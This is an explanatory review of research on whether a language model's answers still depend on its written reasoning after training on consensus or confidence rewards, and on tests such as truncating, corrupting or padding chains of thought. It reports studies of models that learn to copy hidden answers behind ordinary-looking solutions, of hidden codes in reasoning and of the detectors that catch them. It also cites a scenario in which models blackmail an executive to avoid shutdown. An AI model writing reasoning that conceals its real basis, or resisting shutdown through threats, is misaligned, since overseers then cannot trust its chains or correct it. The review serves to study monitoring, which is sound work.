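# Do answers still depend on written reasoning after training on agreement or confidence rewards?

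## Training without correct answers, and what it means for an answer to depend on reasoning

Label-free reinforcement learning trains a language model to reason using problems that come without correct answers. In one common form, the model writes several solutions to the same mathematics problem, and the training program rewards those that reach the most common answer. If five of eight solutions end in 12, two in 15 and one in 20, the program rewards the five that end in 12, whether or not 12 is right, and adjusts the model to make similar solutions more likely.

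Each solution consists of a chain of thought (chain for short), which is the reasoning the model writes out, and a final answer. A rollout is one sampled chain together with its answer. The model computes its answer from both the question and the chain, and may need very little from the chain, so how much the answer depends on the chain has to be measured. Training that rewards agreement or confidence could increase or decrease this dependence.

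### How a reward changes the model

Most of the training discussed here uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a mathematics model. For each question, GRPO samples a group of G rollouts and gives each one a reward r. It then compares every reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

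The result, A, is the rollout's advantage. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write that rollout again, and a negative one less likely. Older methods trained a second network to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's average instead. The full algorithm also limits the size of each update and, in its original form, penalises drift from a reference model.

In the opening case, five rollouts have a reward of 1 and three have 0. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each rollout ending in 12 has an advantage of +0.77 and each of the others −1.29. Advantages depend only on differences within the group, so if all eight rollouts agreed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that question. When nearly all rollouts agree, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it magnifies the remaining differences. The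 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that GRPO therefore gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. With seven votes for 12 and one against, the rollout that disagrees has an advantage of −2.65.

Every token in a rollout, whether it belongs to the chain or to the answer, gets the same advantage. This matters a good deal for what follows. The log-probability of a rollout is a sum of two terms:

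$$\log p(\text{chain}, \text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \log p(\text{chain} \mid \text{question}) + \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{chain})$$

Training can raise the reward through the first term, by making useful chains more likely, and through the second, by making a particular answer more likely given the chain. But the second term also contains the question, so the model may learn to go from the question to the answer without using the chain. GRPO by itself does not favor either outcome.

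### Gold answers, consensus and confidence

GRPO needs a reward, and there are three main kinds. A gold reward is 1 when the final answer matches a known correct answer (the gold answer) and 0 otherwise. A consensus reward is 1 when the final answer matches the one that most of the model's own samples give. A confidence reward is higher when the model concentrates more of its probability on a few possible next tokens as it writes. Consensus and confidence rewards are label-free because the training program computes them from the model's own outputs.

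Suppose that the correct answer in the opening case is 15. Gold and consensus rewards then push the model in nearly opposite directions.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage with gold reward | Advantage with consensus reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| 15 | 2 | +1.73 | −1.29 |
| 20 | 1 | −0.58 | −1.29 |

Over many rounds, this can entrench an error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and its share of the vote then grows.

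Consensus training nevertheless works surprisingly well. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used it to raise the score of a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 12.9 to 40.2 on the AIME 2024 competition problems. *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with only 500 problems, had the model write more, and rewarded answers that matched the majority. After three rounds, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 52.6 on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 49.7 for the same model after one round of training with reference answers on a larger problem set.

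Part of the explanation is that a wrong majority answer still yields many correct rewards. Early in the AIME run, Zuo and colleagues found that the majority answer was right on 37% of problems, but 92% of the individual rewards matched those the gold answer would have given. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most frequent answer made up 16.6% of its predictions. Most wrong rollouts therefore differed from the wrong majority answer and correctly received no reward, like the single 20 in the table.

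*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) adds a batch-level explanation of why consensus rewards can help even when the majority answer is wrong. One update changes parameters that all questions share, and a question's own rollouts account for less than 1% of the resulting change in its output. Errors on different questions point in unrelated directions and largely cancel. In one batch, the consensus update increased the expected gold reward on 82% of the 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong. The runs were short, though, and gold rewards helped more. After 20 steps, the model's majority-answer accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with consensus rewards and to 84.5% with gold rewards.

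The standard example of a confidence reward is Intuitor, which Zhao, Levine and colleagues present in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025). Intuitor keeps GRPO but replaces the gold reward with a confidence score averaged over every token of the rollout. This training raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MATH-500 from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for training with the gold reward.

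Gold and consensus rewards depend only on the final answer, so all five rollouts ending in 12 receive the same reward no matter what their chains contain. A confidence reward depends on the whole text, which is usually mostly the chain, so two rollouts ending in 12 can receive quite different rewards, and training acts directly on the chain's wording.

### Dependence, soundness and disclosure

Causal dependence is the degree to which changing or removing the chain changes the final answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) observed in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that sampling the chain before the answer does not make the chain a cause of the answer. They call reasoning post-hoc if the model produces it after the conclusion is already certain.

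In their measurements, dependence varied widely between tasks within a single model. The chain changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. Dependence also did not closely track how much reasoning improved accuracy. Writing a chain improved accuracy on a logic test by only one percentage point, but that test had the second-highest dependence of the eight tasks. An accuracy gain after label-free training is therefore poor evidence of whether answers depend on the written reasoning.

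*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes two routes by which information can travel from the question to the answer, one through the chain of reasoning and one that bypasses it. A chain may contain everything a reader needs to predict the answer even when the model uses the shortcut, so reading transcripts cannot show which route the model took. Finding out requires an intervention, such as cutting the chain short or planting a mistake in it, to see whether the answer changes.

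Dependence is easy to confuse with soundness, which is whether the steps follow from one another, and with disclosure, which is whether the chain mentions what influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a problem that helps distinguish these properties: find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The hypotenuse is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm.

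A model might write six correct steps and answer 30 when it would have answered 30 without a chain, since this triangle is a stock textbook example. The answer then does not depend on the chain, even though the chain is sound. If the chain instead gives the hypotenuse as 16 and the model answers 33, the answer depends completely on an unsound chain. Barez and colleagues describe a stranger case, in which the chain gives 16 at one step, uses 13 at a later one without comment, and arrives at the right perimeter. The wrong number did not affect the result, although they allow that the answer may still depend on the step as a kind of scaffolding.

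To test disclosure, they add the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt. The model may copy 32 into its last step and answer 32 without ever mentioning the hint. They treat this as a failure of dependence, arguing that the written steps are not the real reasons for the conclusion. Under the definition above, the answer still depends on the chain if the model takes it from the last step, because changing that step would change the answer. The hint then affects the answer through the chain. Conversely, a chain might acknowledge the hint even though the model would have answered 32 without writing anything.

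Experiments also show that a chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the answer and still affect the answer itself. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, planted hints in multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. For every model and dataset, the chain did not mention the hint in at least 80% of these cases. When they replaced those chains with three dots, more than a fifth of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one.

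Much of the literature uses "faithfulness" for some mixture of these properties, so its results need to be sorted by property before they can be compared. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) defines its terms more carefully than most. It distinguishes logical and causal faithfulness from temporal faithfulness, which concerns whether the model keeps writing after its answer is already recoverable. It notes that a valid proof can still contain a long restatement after that point.

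### More dependence or less

Label-free training could plausibly make a model depend more on its written reasoning. When a problem is too hard to answer without working it out, guesses vary but careful calculations tend to give the same number, so calculating carefully is a good way to agree with the other rollouts. For confidence rewards, Zhao and colleagues suggest that training can lead a model to write more detailed steps, which raise its confidence in the final answer. If either mechanism dominates, removing the reasoning should hurt performance more after training than before.

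These rewards could also plausibly make answers depend less on written reasoning. If a model settles on the same answer every time before it writes any reasoning, its rollouts agree perfectly, and it may also write the text leading up to that answer with more confidence. The reasoning would then have little effect on the answer. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Peek at the Answer* that voting rewards can make the tokens of popular answers more likely without improving the model's reasoning. In their experiments, voting-based training often improved accuracy and then ruined it. The model converged on one final answer for entire batches of different problems, so that answer could not have depended much on the reasoning for any of them.

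We can't tell which of these possibilities is right from the length of the chains. Zhao and colleagues found that confidence training lengthened the responses of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Zuo and colleagues found that consensus training shortened the responses of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model by 44% to 73%, depending on problem difficulty. In both cases, the text added or removed could have been either calculation or padding.

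Gold rewards don't depend on how the model reached its answer either. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), a study of models that rate image quality, summarises earlier work as finding that further training after the initial phase weakens the link between chain and answer, and that rewarding correct outcomes raises accuracy without making the chain causally important. A drop in dependence after label-free training might therefore have nothing to do with the missing gold answers. The informative comparison is between models that start out identical and differ only in their reward. There is some reason to expect a difference. With a gold reward, a model that settles on an answer early is rewarded only if the answer is right, so on a hard problem it has to do the necessary computation somewhere. With a consensus reward, a wrong guess is rewarded just as much, provided the model makes the same guess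 each time.

Whether answers still depend on written reasoning matters to people who oversee a model by reading its chains of thought. Jia and colleagues state that a chain is useful for monitoring only when it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A chain that did not shape the answer might still describe the model's reasons correctly, but a reader has little basis for assuming that it does. Many researchers nevertheless treat chains as an account of the model's internal workings. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and 217 of them relied on chains in this way, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

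Label-free training makes the problem more pressing because people want to use it where an overseer often cannot check the answer directly and has to rely on the written reasoning. Fang and colleagues consider fields such as clinical diagnostics, where correct answers are expensive to collect. Zhao and colleagues consider future models whose abilities exceed what humans can easily evaluate.

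## Cutting and corrupting the chain: how dependence is measured

Lanham and colleagues proposed four ways of altering a chain to see whether the answer changes: cutting it short, inserting a mistake, rewording it, or replacing it with meaningless filler. Most later work adapts these methods.

These tests used a 175-billion-parameter chat assistant, eight sets of multiple-choice questions and 100 sampled chains per question. After each chain, the model received a fixed prompt for the single most likely answer. The chains averaged four sentences, and each sentence counted as one step. Current reasoning models write far longer chains, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest, but the methods are still in use.

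### Early answering

In the early-answering test, Lanham and colleagues cut the chain after some number of sentences and had the model answer without any further reasoning. They did not change the question, the remaining sentences or the answer prompt. If the model gives the same answer as it did after the full chain, the missing sentences made no difference to the answer. If this happens even when most of the chain is missing, the chain is probably post-hoc.

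Repeating the cut after every sentence gives a same-answer curve S(t), which is the share of forced answers that match the final answer when the model sees a fraction t of the chain. The area over the curve (AOC) summarises it in one number:

$$\text{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 S(t)\,dt$$

An AOC near 0 means that the model gives the same answer as it does with the full chain, wherever the chain stops. A higher AOC means that it needs more of the chain to reach that answer.

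Suppose a researcher cuts each of two chains at five points and samples five forced answers at each point. Chain A solves the triangle problem from the previous section and ends with the answer 30. Chain B works through a longer word problem and ends with the answer 84.

| Share of the chain kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A: forced answers of 30 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
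| Chain B: forced answers of 84 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Joining the points with straight lines and adding up the trapezoids underneath gives:

$$\text{AOC}_A = 1 - 0.25\left(\tfrac{0.8}{2} + 1 + 1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 0.025$$

$$\text{AOC}_B = 1 - 0.25\left(\tfrac{0}{2} + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 0.575$$

Chain A looks post-hoc, because the model usually answers 30 with no chain. Most of the change in chain B comes between the halfway and three-quarter points, so the sentences there probably contain the decisive calculation. The value at 0% depends only on the model, the question and the final answer, because none of the chain is left.

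### Adding mistakes

Inserting a mistake into the chain gives the model false information to work with, rather than only removing information as a cut does. Lanham and colleagues had a second model rewrite one sentence of the chain to contain an error. They kept the question and the earlier sentences, discarded the later ones, and let the original model continue from the error to a new answer. An unchanged answer suggests that the chain is post-hoc, although the model may also have noticed the error and corrected it.

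In one of their questions, 30% of a population own at least one television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the task is to find the share of the population with at least four. The original chain multiplied the two figures and reached the correct 7.2%. After the second model changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model being tested continued from there to 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%. The correct figures were still in the question, so its answer depended on the chain.

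The model has to rewrite everything after the mistake. Otherwise, it could copy its answer from the last sentence of the original chain, and the chain would look irrelevant even if every step had mattered when the model first wrote it.

The two tests gave similar rankings of the eight tasks:

| Task | Accuracy without a chain | AOC, early answering | AOC, adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
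| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 68% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Dependence was generally highest on the tasks where the model did worst without a chain, which makes sense if the model relies on the chain when it cannot answer directly. Adding mistakes to the chain produced a higher AOC than cutting it on every task. Some of that difference may be chance, because two chains sampled separately for the same question can end in different answers even when neither contains an added mistake.

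Cutting a chain and adding mistakes to it can also give different results. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary chains with chains in which the model breaks the question into smaller questions and answers each in turn. The early-answering test showed little difference between them, with an area over the curve of 10.8 for ordinary chains and 11.7 for decomposed ones on a scale from 0 to 100. But adding mistakes changed 9.6% of answers after ordinary chains and 28.7% after decomposed ones.

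### Rewording and filler

The paraphrasing test checks whether a chain's wording carries information that a human reader would miss, such as a code in its punctuation. Lanham and colleagues had a language model reword the opening sentences without seeing the question, then let the original model finish the chain and answer. They did not reword whole chains, because the last sentences usually state the answer and a paraphrase would preserve it. A drop in accuracy would have suggested a hidden code, but accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task. This does not show whether the chains were post-hoc, because rewording a chain that has no effect on the answer would also leave accuracy unchanged.

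Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* reports a later check on an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers paraphrased 10,000 of its correct mathematics chains and trained the underlying base model to write in the paraphrased style. The resulting model scored very close to one trained from the same base on the original chains. They used training because editing chains as the model writes them can hurt performance for unrelated reasons. For example, asking the model to divide its reasoning into blocks, with no paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy by 7%.

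Replacing the chain with filler tests whether it helps only by giving the model more tokens over which to compute. Lanham and colleagues replaced the entire chain with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain they had sampled, and kept the question and answer prompt. Accuracy did not rise with more dots, and on two tasks it fell slightly. A rise would have meant that the model was doing useful work that never appeared in writing.

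That result no longer holds for every model. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Kimi K2.5, an open-weight reasoning model, wrote filler instead of reasoning in words. Its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. But the benefit seems confined to certain problems. *Think Fast* (2026) tested frontier models with up to 1,000 filler tokens and found no overall effect across its benchmarks, though repeating the question helped some models a little.

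Filler can also test dependence directly if the researcher compares answers instead of accuracy. The test is then like early answering with an empty chain, except that the model still has about as much text in its context. If the model gives the same answer when dots replace the reasoning, the content of the chain was not needed to produce it.

### Harder questions and larger models

For their experiments on model size, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure of dependence, which was how often the answer changed when the whole chain was removed. A 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one on seven of the eight tasks. On six tasks, it changed its answer more often than any other model, larger or smaller. The researchers suspect that the models smaller than this could not yet make good use of a chain, since chains hardly improved their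 accuracy.

On addition problems with between two and sixteen numbers, dependence fell as the models grew and rose as the problems got harder. Together with the differences between tasks, this suggests that dependence mostly reflects whether a particular model can solve a particular problem without writing anything down.

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, found a similar pattern when they tested four open-weight models on the same exam questions in eight languages. On questions that mainly require knowledge, replacing one word of the chain with its opposite shifted the probability of 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, a language the models have seen far less of. Among questions that a model answered validly in both languages, the altered word changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. On mathematics and logic questions the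 gap was much smaller, with 73 changes only in Yoruba and 40 only in English. They suggest that a model can often recall a fact in English but needs its chain in Yoruba, while a calculation takes work in any language.

A model that gets better at a set of questions during training may need its chains less for that reason alone, whatever reward it was trained on. This complicates comparisons between models before and after training. A model trained on gold labels is therefore most useful as a comparison when its accuracy is similar to that of the model trained on agreement or confidence rewards.

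### Where recent models settle

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied early answering to three recent reasoning models on mathematics, logic and science problems. They forced an answer after every sentence of the chain and compared it with the model's own answer after the full chain. They also recorded the probability the model gave each forced answer.

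This probability usually jumped instead of climbing steadily. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest increase the commitment boundary. It came 43% to 68% of the way through the chain for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset, but only 13% to 23% for Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The study excluded questions that the model answered correctly without a chain, so even chains that contributed something to the answer often continued long after the commitment boundary.

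They then corrupted numbers before or after the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. To test the text before the boundary, they cut the chain at that point, changed some of the remaining numbers and forced the model to answer. To test the text after it, they kept the full chain and changed only the later numbers.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged, corruption before the boundary | Answer unchanged, corruption after the boundary |
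|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more. The model did not need the later text to reach its answer, but errors there could still change it. Changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers, so it is a little too strong to call the later text epiphenomenal, as Scalena and colleagues do, meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it.

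Here, the commitment point is the step after which the forced answer no longer differs from the final one. Other definitions can give quite different results. Parekh and Goyal use the earliest point at which the forced answer is correct, which requires a gold answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also uses gold answers but requires every later forced answer to be correct. In its arithmetic experiments, models could often answer correctly from the question alone, were less often correct when forced to answer partway through the chain, and became consistently correct only near the end. Parekh and Goyal's definition would have made these chains look post-hoc from the start.

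### Probabilities instead of answers

Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. If cutting the chain lowers the probability of the model's answer from 0.98 to 0.60, the forced answer is still the same, although the chain plainly contributed to it. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, measure this contribution as a drop in log-probability. For a question q, a chain of steps r₁ to rₙ and a final answer a, the effect of removing step i and everything after it is:

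$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

A score of 0 means the answer is as likely after the earlier steps alone as after the full chain. A score of 2 means the answer is e² (about 7.4) times less likely without the later steps. In the example of 0.98 and 0.60, the score is 0.49. The formula uses the model's own answer, so it needs no gold answer.

Swaroop and colleagues averaged these drops over the steps of each chain. For a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned only for accuracy, the average was 3.47 on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and 0.15 on StrategyQA, which contains yes-or-no questions that combine several facts. Removing steps therefore made the answer about 32 times less likely on the mathematics problems and only 1.2 times less likely on the factual questions. Two other models showed the same contrast.

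The size of the log-probability drop also depends on how researchers alter the chain. When the researchers replaced one step with an irrelevant fact and let the model rewrite the later steps, Qwen3-8B's average drop on GSM8K was 0.58. When they kept the original later steps, it was 0.43. Both were much smaller than the 3.47 drop from removing steps, partly because the model can recover from one bad step or take the answer from the later ones. So log-probability drops are comparable only when researchers alter the chain in the same way.

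In one example, Qwen3-4B was asked whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, an energetic form of dance music, at a funeral. The model wrote four sound reasoning steps and answered that it would. Replacing any one step and letting the model continue changed the log-probability of the answer by 0.000, so the answer does not seem to depend on any single step.

Resck and colleagues compared three ways of scoring the same alterations: whether the answer changes, the drop in its probability, and the drop in its log-probability. The two probability measures ranked chains almost identically, and all three agreed fairly well, with correlations of at least 0.67. The choice of score still matters for models trained on confidence. Suppose training raises the probability of an answer from 0.5 to 0.9, and removing the chain halves that probability both before and after training. The drop in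 probability grows from 0.25 to 0.45, which looks like greater dependence, but the drop in log-probability stays at 0.69.

### Probes that need no gold answer

Researchers can also study dependence by deliberately creating a shortcut and checking whether a test detects its use. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models on mathematics problems whose prompts contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. The models learned to copy the answer while writing what looked like ordinary solutions.

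The detection method TRACE cuts the chain at several points, samples the answers the model gives when forced to respond there, and plots their average reward. A model that copies the answer earns the reward from the start, so the area under its curve is large. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way, TRACE detected copied answers with an F1 score near 1.0, while a much larger model that read the chains for signs of cheating scored about 0.7. F1 combines the share of cases a detector catches with the share of the cases it flags that are correct.

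TRACE has to score each forced answer, which is usually impossible without gold answers. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, therefore compare forced answers with the model's own final answer, as the original early-answering test does, but they do so separately for each chain. They cut the chain every 30 tokens, sample five forced answers at each cut, and let c(t) be the share that match the final answer. The self-commitment latency is the fraction of the chain at which this share first reaches 80%:

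$$\tau = \min\{t : c(t) \ge 0.8\}$$

In the worked example, chain A has a latency of 0 and chain B has a latency of 0.75.

Shen and colleagues tested this on 50 GSM8K problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model solved each problem once normally and once with a hint that gave the correct answer. The median latency was 0.727 without the hint and 0.032 with it, so with the hint, the answer had typically settled about 3% of the way through the chain.

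They measured how well latency separates the two kinds of chain with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary chain has a higher latency than a randomly chosen hinted one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Latency scored 0.878, and 0.931 on the 40 problems that the model answered correctly both times, so it was not just detecting wrong answers. The average of 1 − c(t) over all cuts, which is close to the area over the curve, scored 0.904, slightly better than latency's 0.878. A measure of reversals, in which the model moves away from its final answer and back again, scored only 0.520, although they had originally expected honest reasoning to show them.

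This was a fairly easy test because the hint stayed in the prompt when the researchers forced early answers, so the model could copy it. Label-free training leaves no hint in the prompt, and any shortcut the model learned would be in its parameters. The result shows that latency changes when an answer is available early, but not how well it would detect a weaker or more gradual change. A passing guess can also count as a settled answer, because latency records only the first time c(t) reaches the threshold.

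Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, avoid repeated sampling. Their framework, ConfLens, tracks a model's confidence through the chain and takes the area under the resulting curve, so a high score means that the model was confident early. To measure confidence, they use the Distributional Answer Commitment Score (DACS). After each step, they insert a marker that makes the model begin its answer, then calculate the negative entropy of the probabilities p(v) that it gives to each possible next token v:

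$$C = \sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

If the model puts all its probability on one token, C is 0. If it divides its probability equally among four tokens, C is −1.39. Computing C takes one calculation per step instead of a batch of sampled answers.

The researchers created three kinds of shortcut for mathematics problems. The explicit hint was a statement that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain number. The implicit hint was the answer disguised as a question number, which the model learned to use during training. The reward-bias setting had no hint, but the training program also rewarded any answer divisible by 5. The researchers counted a response as a shortcut only if it stopped passing once they removed the hint or the faulty reward rule. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing shortcuts from ordinary reasoning.

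| Model | Method | Explicit hint | Implicit hint | Reward bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | ConfLens with DACS | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.928 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TRACE | 0.702 | 0.923 | 0.941 |
| Qwen3-4B | ConfLens with DACS | 0.800 | 0.858 | 0.904 |
| Qwen3-4B | TRACE | 0.768 | 0.882 | 0.866 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ConfLens with DACS | 0.827 | 0.944 | 0.952 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TRACE | 0.808 | 0.952 | 0.933 |

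For Qwen2.5-3B with reward bias, Zhang and colleagues also give a figure of 0.904. ConfLens did about as well as TRACE without checking any answers, and took 0.35 seconds per question with Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 3.82 for TRACE. It was less reliable on coding problems, where it scored between 0.637 and 0.774 with the same model. Code answers tend to be longer, and next-token probabilities are less informative about a long answer than about a short number.

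The reward-bias setting is the closest of the three to consensus training, because the model earns rewards for answers that may be wrong. It also shows why a measure based on gold answers can mislead. Zhang and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of the gold answer at each step. This gave an AUROC of 0.947 for implicit hints but only 0.100 for reward bias, far worse than guessing. With reward bias, the model settled early on a wrong answer, so the gold answer's probability stayed low throughout. The measure could fail in the same way on a model that has learned to repeat a wrong majority answer.

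DACS measures whether the model is sure of some answer, even if that answer is not its final one. Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b often favoured one or more answers on mathematics problems before abandoning them, and that it gave these temporary guesses an average probability of 0.69. DACS would count much of this as early commitment, even though the later reasoning changed the answer. Latency is less prone to this error because it compares each forced answer with the final one, so it makes sense to use both measures and examine the chains on which they disagree.

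## What the tests can and cannot show about a trained model

Cutting or corrupting a chain of thought shows whether the answer changes, but the reason it changes or stays the same is open to interpretation. Lanham and colleagues warned that a chain may be faithful even if it is post-hoc, and unfaithful even if it is not. They had no independent view of the model's internal reasoning, so they could not check their tests against it. Later researchers have looked for such a check in human judgements and in the model's internal activity.

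### When the answer stays the same

When a model's written reasoning is cut, the model may give the same answer simply because the question is easy, as with the 5-12-13 triangle. The written steps may still match what the model does internally.

The cut may also come after the step that determined the answer. In chain B from the previous section, most forced answers were already 84 at the three-quarter mark, and the last quarter may have been a check, which could have changed the answer only if it had found an error. This would explain why corrupting the later numbers changed some of gpt-oss-20b's answers even though removing them did not. Scalena and colleagues also caution that text after the commitment boundary may have uses that a forced answer cannot reveal, such as adjusting the model's confidence or supporting later turns of a conversation.

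Human judgements of faithfulness can even point the opposite way from a test. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared human labels for 633 chains with a score based on removing one step at a time. For a chain of T steps and an answer a, the score is the average change in the answer's probability:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left|\,p(a \mid \text{chain}) - p(a \mid \text{chain without step } i)\,\right|$$

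A randomly chosen faithful chain outscored a randomly chosen unfaithful one only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing, even though faithful chains should score higher. Among correct answers, the chains that annotators considered faithful averaged 0.230, and those they considered post-hoc averaged 0.405. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved the problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, whereas a rationalisation tied to one answer cannot recover.

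They conclude that the score measures how tightly the answer is coupled to the text. This criticism only partly applies to a study of causal dependence, because coupling is close to what such a study is meant to measure. Still, a low score is poor evidence of rationalisation. The human labels also have a weakness, because the annotators probably knew which answers were correct.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes a way to test faithfulness measures without annotators. Researchers edit a model's knowledge so they know which of two explanations is faithful, then check whether a measure scores that one higher. According to Angdembay and colleagues, prominent measures often do no better than chance on this test.

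### When the answer changes

If a model's answer changes when its chain of thought is altered, that does not show that the model needed the original chain. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on four sets of two-choice questions. They took chains that had led to correct answers and either replaced them with an ellipsis or rewrote them to support the wrong answer.

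When the ellipsis replaced the chain, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. With the misleading chain, every model changed more than half of its answers on Anachronisms, a task about spotting historical impossibilities. Chains also improved accuracy least on this task. The models could usually answer without a chain but followed a misleading one. Testing only with misleading chains would therefore have suggested strong dependence.

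An edit can also change the answer just by confusing the model. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which requires the answer to follow from the model's intermediate results before the edit and from the edited results afterwards. If a researcher changes the hypotenuse in the triangle problem to 16, only an answer of 33 meets this standard. An answer of 31 would mean the edit affected the model in some other way, and 30 could mean the model ignored the number or corrected the mistake.

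Another difficulty is that an edited chain is usually text the model would not have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Thought Branches*, using a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or similar thoughts into the chain. Handwritten sentences, and sentences from other chains, had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. When the researchers instead resampled until the model produced such a sentence itself, the effects were much larger, and some sentences eliminated blackmail.

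The models ignored 24.5% of the handwritten insertions and 11.4% of the resampled ones. They also tended to restate ideas the researchers had removed. An artificial edit can therefore make a chain look less influential than it is, although the misleading chains on Anachronisms had the opposite effect.

Cutting the chain short avoids inserting unnatural steps, so Swaroop and colleagues used it to check their other interventions. But it still stops the model where it would have continued and makes it answer. Jia and colleagues leave the text unchanged and use attention masks to block the model from reading chosen parts of its context. They then compare its normal answers with those it gives when information can reach the answer only through the chain or only from the question. Masking also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, so it reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

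### Does the measure just track accuracy?

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, examined the simplest dependence measure, which is how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain. They tested three families of open models on the same eight tasks that Lanham and colleagues had used. Three of their results show why the measure is hard to interpret:

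| Model and task | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, AQuA | 24.8% | 24.8% | 99.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, AQuA | 26.0% | 35.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama 2 70B, ARC Easy | 92.4% | 91.8% | 91.9% |

Pythia 70M is a tiny model that cannot solve these problems and nearly always picks the same letter. When the researchers put the options in a different order for the two prompts, it gave the same answer to both only 24.0% of the time. Accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in same-answer rates across models and tasks before this change and 86% after it.

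Bentham and colleagues' main correction for letter preference divides the same-answer rate by how often a model repeats a letter after the options are shuffled. This gave a figure of 74%. As printed, the formula can only raise a score, but they report that it lowered the scores of weak models, so the reordering experiment is easier to interpret. They advise against using the same-answer rate to assess faithfulness.

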